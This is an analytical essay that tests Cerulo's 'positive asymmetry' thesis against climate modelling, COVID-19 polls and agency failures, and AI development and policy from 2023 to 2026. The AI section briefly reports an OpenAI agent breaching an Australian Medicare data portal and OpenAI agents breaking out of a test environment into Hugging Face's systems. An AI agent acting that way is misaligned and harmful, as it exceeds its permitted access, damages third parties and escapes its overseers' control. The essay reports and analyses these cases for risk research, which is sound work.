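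Modellers may, however, leave out catastrophe because they lack the data to calibrate it, rather than because they are optimistic. They estimate how much damage each degree of warming does using data from past weather, which includes no global collapse. Forecasters face a similar difficulty. Skilled forecasters working for the Good Judgment Project put the chance that climate change will help to cause human extinction at about 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2300. Davidson and Kemp reply that there is no strong evidence that such forecasts beat random guesses over periods of decades.

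They also warn of a "stomp reflex", in which fear of a catastrophe leads governments to take emergency powers and keep them. Their example is the threat of nuclear war, which concentrated power and secrecy at the top of the American state. This is a problem for Cerulo, who thinks that webs with autonomous parts handle disasters best and hierarchies handle them worst, because a vivid fear of disaster may push a society towards hierarchy. Fox reported signs of this early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, used the pandemic to obtain the power to rule by decree without a time limit, and police in Kenya killed at least twelve people while enforcing a curfew.

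### What the COVID-19 polls measured

Cerulo returned to her thesis in April 2020, when Covid-19 had killed close to 90,000 people. She admitted that stockpiling and mask-wearing suggested some people were now considering the worst. But she thought most were behaving as her research predicted, assuming that "this will never happen to me". Crowds had gone to Daytona for spring break and to Washington for the cherry blossoms despite severe warnings.

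Her figures come from three polls. In February, 56 percent of Americans were worried the virus would spread, but 55 percent were not too worried about their own communities. In March, 47 percent thought it posed a high threat to the stock market or the global economy, but fewer than one in five thought it posed a high threat to them personally. Only 25 percent expected to stop attending public events, and only 17 percent expected to cancel a personal trip. In a poll dated 17 March, as states were beginning to issue quarantine orders, about 40 percent felt people were blowing the virus out of proportion.

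These numbers are clearer evidence of complacency than of positive asymmetry. The two percentages in the February poll add up to 111, so at least 11 percent of respondents were worried about the virus in general but not about their own community. The true figure could be much higher, but we can't tell from the published totals. The question about personal threat is also ambiguous. Fox put the fatality rate at perhaps 1 percent, with deaths concentrated among older people and the already ill. A healthy thirty-year-old who denied being at high risk was probably right, but could still infect a grandparent.

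All three polls also asked about concern or likelihood, whereas Cerulo's thesis is about how much detail people picture. Her best evidence on detail is her remark that, at virtual cocktail hours and teas, she and her friends discussed isolation and the difficulty of getting groceries, but never catching the disease or dying from it. She added that many people had no idea whom to contact if they developed symptoms. Her theory predicts this kind of gap, but she gave no figure for how many people had it.

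Fox explains the same complacency without assuming a standing bias towards the best. She uses the "fear-apathy cycle", which Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porreca described in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In their account, people panic during an outbreak and then forget about it, so governments neglect the early measures that would do most good. Memory drives the cycle, as it does in Cerulo's theory. SARS and MERS, another deadly coronavirus disease, had both stayed contained, and swine flu had killed fewer people than experts predicted. These examples reassured people that the new virus would fade too, even though containing SARS had taken a great deal of work.

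Fox also points to the disease itself. COVID-19 often resembled flu, killed through familiar complications such as pneumonia and largely spared healthy children. Zika, which harmed unborn babies, had alarmed the public far more. A constant cultural preference for the best cannot explain why the same public reacted so differently to two viruses. The worst case had also been publicly discussed. Experts had long expected such an outbreak, the film *Contagion* had dramatised one, and a few months before the virus appeared an independent monitoring board had reported that the world was unprepared for a pandemic.

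### The WHO and the CDC

Cerulo also made a prediction in the April essay, which she could not do for the four crises in her book because she already knew how they had ended. She classed both the WHO and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, as weblike. She concluded that they "will simply be more effective than any national government" in limiting the damage.

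Events during the COVID-19 pandemic went against Cerulo. In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO had set up at the request of its member states, concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency at least a week before 30 January 2020, when it did. The Panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments chose to wait and see even after the declaration. It also found that the WHO lacked the power to do its job, and recommended letting the WHO publish information and send investigators without first getting a government's approval.

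The CDC had a worse record. In February 2020 it sent American laboratories a faulty test for the virus, which delayed widespread testing by weeks as the disease began to spread. In her essay, Cerulo blames governments for failing to secure testing equipment, but in the United States the CDC was responsible for some of that failure. In August 2022 its director, Rochelle Walensky, announced the results of a review she had ordered. She said the agency's performance "did not reliably meet expectations", and promised to share data faster and give the public clearer guidance.

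The comparison between health organisations and national governments was never clean. The CDC is part of a national government, so it falls on both sides. The WHO runs no national health service and cannot order restaurants to close, and nobody can say how many deaths it would have prevented with a government's powers. Cerulo herself praised Singapore, which has a highly centralised government, for investing in its health organisations before the disaster.

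Cerulo had called the CDC a web before anyone reviewed its performance. A defender could now say that it turned out to be a hierarchy, with slow channels and rigid boundaries, and that description may be fair. But if researchers can change an organisation's label once they know how it did, the theory will fit every outcome. They would need to classify organisations by features they can observe beforehand, such as how many levels a report must pass through and whether a local office can act without permission.

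The pandemic also provided separate evidence on two features that Cerulo's web combines, a free flow of information and autonomy for the parts. The Panel found that national responses worked best where it was clear who had the authority to decide, where governments could coordinate different levels and groups, and where leaders heeded scientific advice. This finding supports Cerulo's emphasis on information, since leaders cannot heed advice that never reaches them. It gives much less support to autonomy, which also left the WHO's member states free to ignore its warning, as many did in February 2020.

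## AI developers and AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often warn about its dangers, so the field is an awkward fit for a theory about cultures that hide their worst cases. No published study appears to apply positive asymmetry to AI by name, which means that any account of AI in Cerulo's terms is a new interpretation of evidence that others gathered for other purposes.

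### Drift and limited imagination

The closest work builds on Vaughan rather than Cerulo. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It finds four mechanisms at work. Pressure to release products means that people who urge caution have to prove a system dangerous, when its makers should have to prove it safe. Each release that passes without disaster makes the next one look safer. Division of labour keeps safety findings from the people who decide on releases. Outside oversight is weak, because developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results.

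Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that all three comparison cases ended badly, so the cases can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to disaster. They also concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not prevent drift while the structures stay the same, but admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

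*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to Cerulo's subject, listing "limited imagination around what could go wrong" among the reasons organisations underestimate risk. Designers may assume that a system can behave in fewer ways than it can. One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It used past spending on a patient as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower spending for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that it could enter this way. In Cerulo's terms, their concept of the danger had too little detail for them to recognise it.

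Kroll and colleagues also give examples involving unwelcome news. When Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, it changed the assumptions in its model, which looks like a form of recasting. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving critics the job of tracing plausible paths to failure, but they warn that in experiments an official devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues regard the dissent as a formality.

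### Do people in AI see the worst case?

In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Since half of them answered 5 percent or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same survey's finding that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

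These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a repeat in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

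Company leaders are just as open. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an audience in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* adds that he was more focused on the other 75 percent.

A year later, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered the researcher's warning, which followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Scribner (2026) discussed the question for general readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. About two-thirds of Americans in a poll saw a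 moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). By September 2026, most people could see the worst case for AI.

Forecasters also expect smaller disasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent.

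### How much detail is there?

Like the COVID-19 polls, these numbers don't measure how clearly people picture the outcome. "Really, really badly" could mean a ruined economy, a dictatorship or human extinction, and a person can give it a 25 percent chance without having decided which.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers seldom considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or how people would react. This is the kind of positive asymmetry found in climate research, where people often mentioned catastrophe but rarely studied it. However, Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and reports, where much of the writing on AI risk appears and where the analysis may be fuller. Unlike Cerulo, they want less attention to the greatest possible harm and more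 to how institutions use AI now.

Evidence from conversation points against positive asymmetry. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Across all topics, guests gave an average of 5.85 premises for a pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 for an optimistic one. If these guests found bad futures harder to think about, they should have given fewer premises for pessimistic conclusions. The measure is indirect, however, because it counts reasons for expecting a disaster rather than details of the disaster. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt a need to argue at greater length.

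Amodei has described both the best and worst cases for AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) set out in detail how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers. He described the best case first, as Cerulo would expect, but he then described the worst case in specific terms too.

One worry about describing a worst case in more detail is that it persuades newcomers partly because they have little to check it against. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, followed by a longer discussion that included counterarguments. Soares and Kestin, who led the discussion, compared the answers of 89 people before and after. The median estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from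 the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The result fits the worry, although people who chose to attend this talk are not typical and some may have felt pressure to agree.

### Naming a worst case and planning for it

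A company can say in an interview that a worst case could happen, and perhaps give a probability. Planning for it means deciding beforehand who will do what, at which sign of trouble and with what authority, which takes staff and money and sometimes requires a delay.

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts grade the leading developers. In both editions from 2025, no company received more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. The institute campaigns on this issue, and the experts relied largely on what companies disclosed, so a firm with a good private plan could have received a poor grade. The grades also predate the events of 2026. Even so, the low grades are striking for companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe.

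Anthropic has since provided a counterexample to Cerulo's view that organisations rarely act on a danger before it has done any harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

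The delay is small compared with the danger Amodei describes. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Whether the delay amounts to planning depends on what Anthropic does with the time and whether it has decided which findings would make it wait longer.

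### A breach in June, a warning in September

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

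The warning came about three months after the breach, and the dates don't show why. OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, in which case the fault lay in its monitoring. If staff knew in June, either the report stalled inside the company or somebody decided to hold it back. Only a stalled report would fit Cerulo's account of the M-form organisation, a rigid hierarchy in which news from below gets lost. A decision to stay silent would suggest that managers understood the consequences of disclosure well.

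OpenAI reported another incident faster. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI published a report on 26 August. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that the dangers they describe are no longer hypothetical.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep warnings off paper. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote advice from lawyers that an engineer's email about a possible fault can later help the other side in court. An engineer who follows that advice leaves no record of the worst case, even if he or she sees it clearly. This makes it harder to test Cerulo's thesis with company records, because records that never mention a disaster may reflect legal caution rather than a failure to imagine one.

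### The president's "hoax" and the demand for evidence

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

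In about two months, the president went from dismissing the worst case to acknowledging risks in very general terms. "Bad elements" is too vague for officials to prepare for. That vagueness makes the later remarks fit Cerulo's thesis better than the earlier one, because a person can call a danger a hoax while picturing it clearly. The condition about China, though, is an argument about competition and does not reflect a failure of imagination.

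Scientists, too, have disparaged people who raise the worst case. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposed commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough ceiling for acceptable risk. The median researcher's estimate of 5 percent is 500,000 times higher, although a risk per flight is not directly comparable to the risk from a whole technology.

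The label "fearmongering" stigmatises pessimists in the way Cerulo describes. But the editors were not optimists, since they wanted more attention to harms that AI was already doing, as do Kroll and colleagues and Bareis and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about which bad outcome deserves attention, and a theory about a preference for the best case does little to explain that.

Other policymakers have asked for proof. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for advanced AI, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that such a standard systematically neglects some risks. Researchers study what they can measure, companies choose what to disclose, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. A rule that accepts only observed harm as evidence could therefore have the same effect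 as eclipsing, which removes the worst cases from view, even if the people applying the rule are not hopeful.

For their solution, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including requirements to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required developers to document how they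 would shut a system down.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. The calls do resemble those tactics, but this does not show that the people who ask for evidence about AI are wrong or insincere, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them as a single group.

### Competition

Developers may neglect a worst case even when they can describe it well. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if it keeps building advanced AI and 24 percent if it stops, because its rivals will continue. Stopping would end the company's business and reduce the risk by one percentage point. That reduction would matter a great deal to humanity, but nearly all of the benefit would go to people outside the company. If the company also believes that it is more careful than its rivals, it may conclude that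 stopping would increase the danger.

This account does not depend on a cultural blind spot, and unlike Cerulo's, it explains why the people who give the most alarming estimates keep building AI. It also fits the policies they ask for. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would make every leading developer assess risks and wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

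Competition explains missing plans less well, because writing down who would shut a system down, and on what evidence, delays work far less than stopping for six weeks. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the two explanations are linked, since under steady pressure to release, people who at first accept a risk reluctantly may come to regard it as normal.

### AI as a normal technology

Other critics argue that policy should not start from catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They also discuss catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions. They call this a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and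 that research could settle the question. They argue, for example, that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

They also reject estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They think precaution has risks too. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same faults. They prefer resilience, meaning steps taken now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, which is close to the lesson Weick drew from Cerulo's book. Price's principle does not defeat this argument, because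 a particular remedy can make matters worse even when the danger deserves serious attention.

The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expected risks to arise mainly when people put AI to use, after it had proved itself in less important work, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing. The harm was far from catastrophic, however, and the stronger defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for likely targets would help against such attacks whatever their cause.

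They disagree with Casper and colleagues about how to treat catastrophic risk, but both groups want incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other policies that produce evidence. Governments could adopt these policies without first deciding whose view of the future is right.

### Telling culture from incentives

The most direct test would be to ask developers' staff, in confidence, to describe the best and the worst that AI might bring by a certain year, and then compare the two descriptions. If competition is the whole explanation, they should be about equally detailed. Repeating the test with university researchers, who have no product to release, would show whether any gap comes from commercial life or from the wider culture.

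Another test is whether companies neglect cheap precautions. Competitive pressure gives a company a motive to skip a costly delay but little motive to skip making a list of emergency contacts. If companies neglect both, competition cannot be the only cause. Researchers would also have to allow for the fear of lawsuits, perhaps by comparing companies before and after a law that protects safety records from use in court.

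Barkett and colleagues propose studying successive versions of developers' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, or competitive events, such as a rival's release, if standards are slipping. That comparison alone would not reveal a cultural bias, but researchers could also check whether the same documents describe failure more exactly over time.

A law that slowed all the leading developers equally would provide even better evidence. If they soon wrote detailed plans for the worst case, competition had probably been the main obstacle. If their plans stayed vague even though nobody could gain by rushing, Cerulo's explanation would look much stronger. A comparison with Chinese developers could then show whether the vagueness was particularly American.
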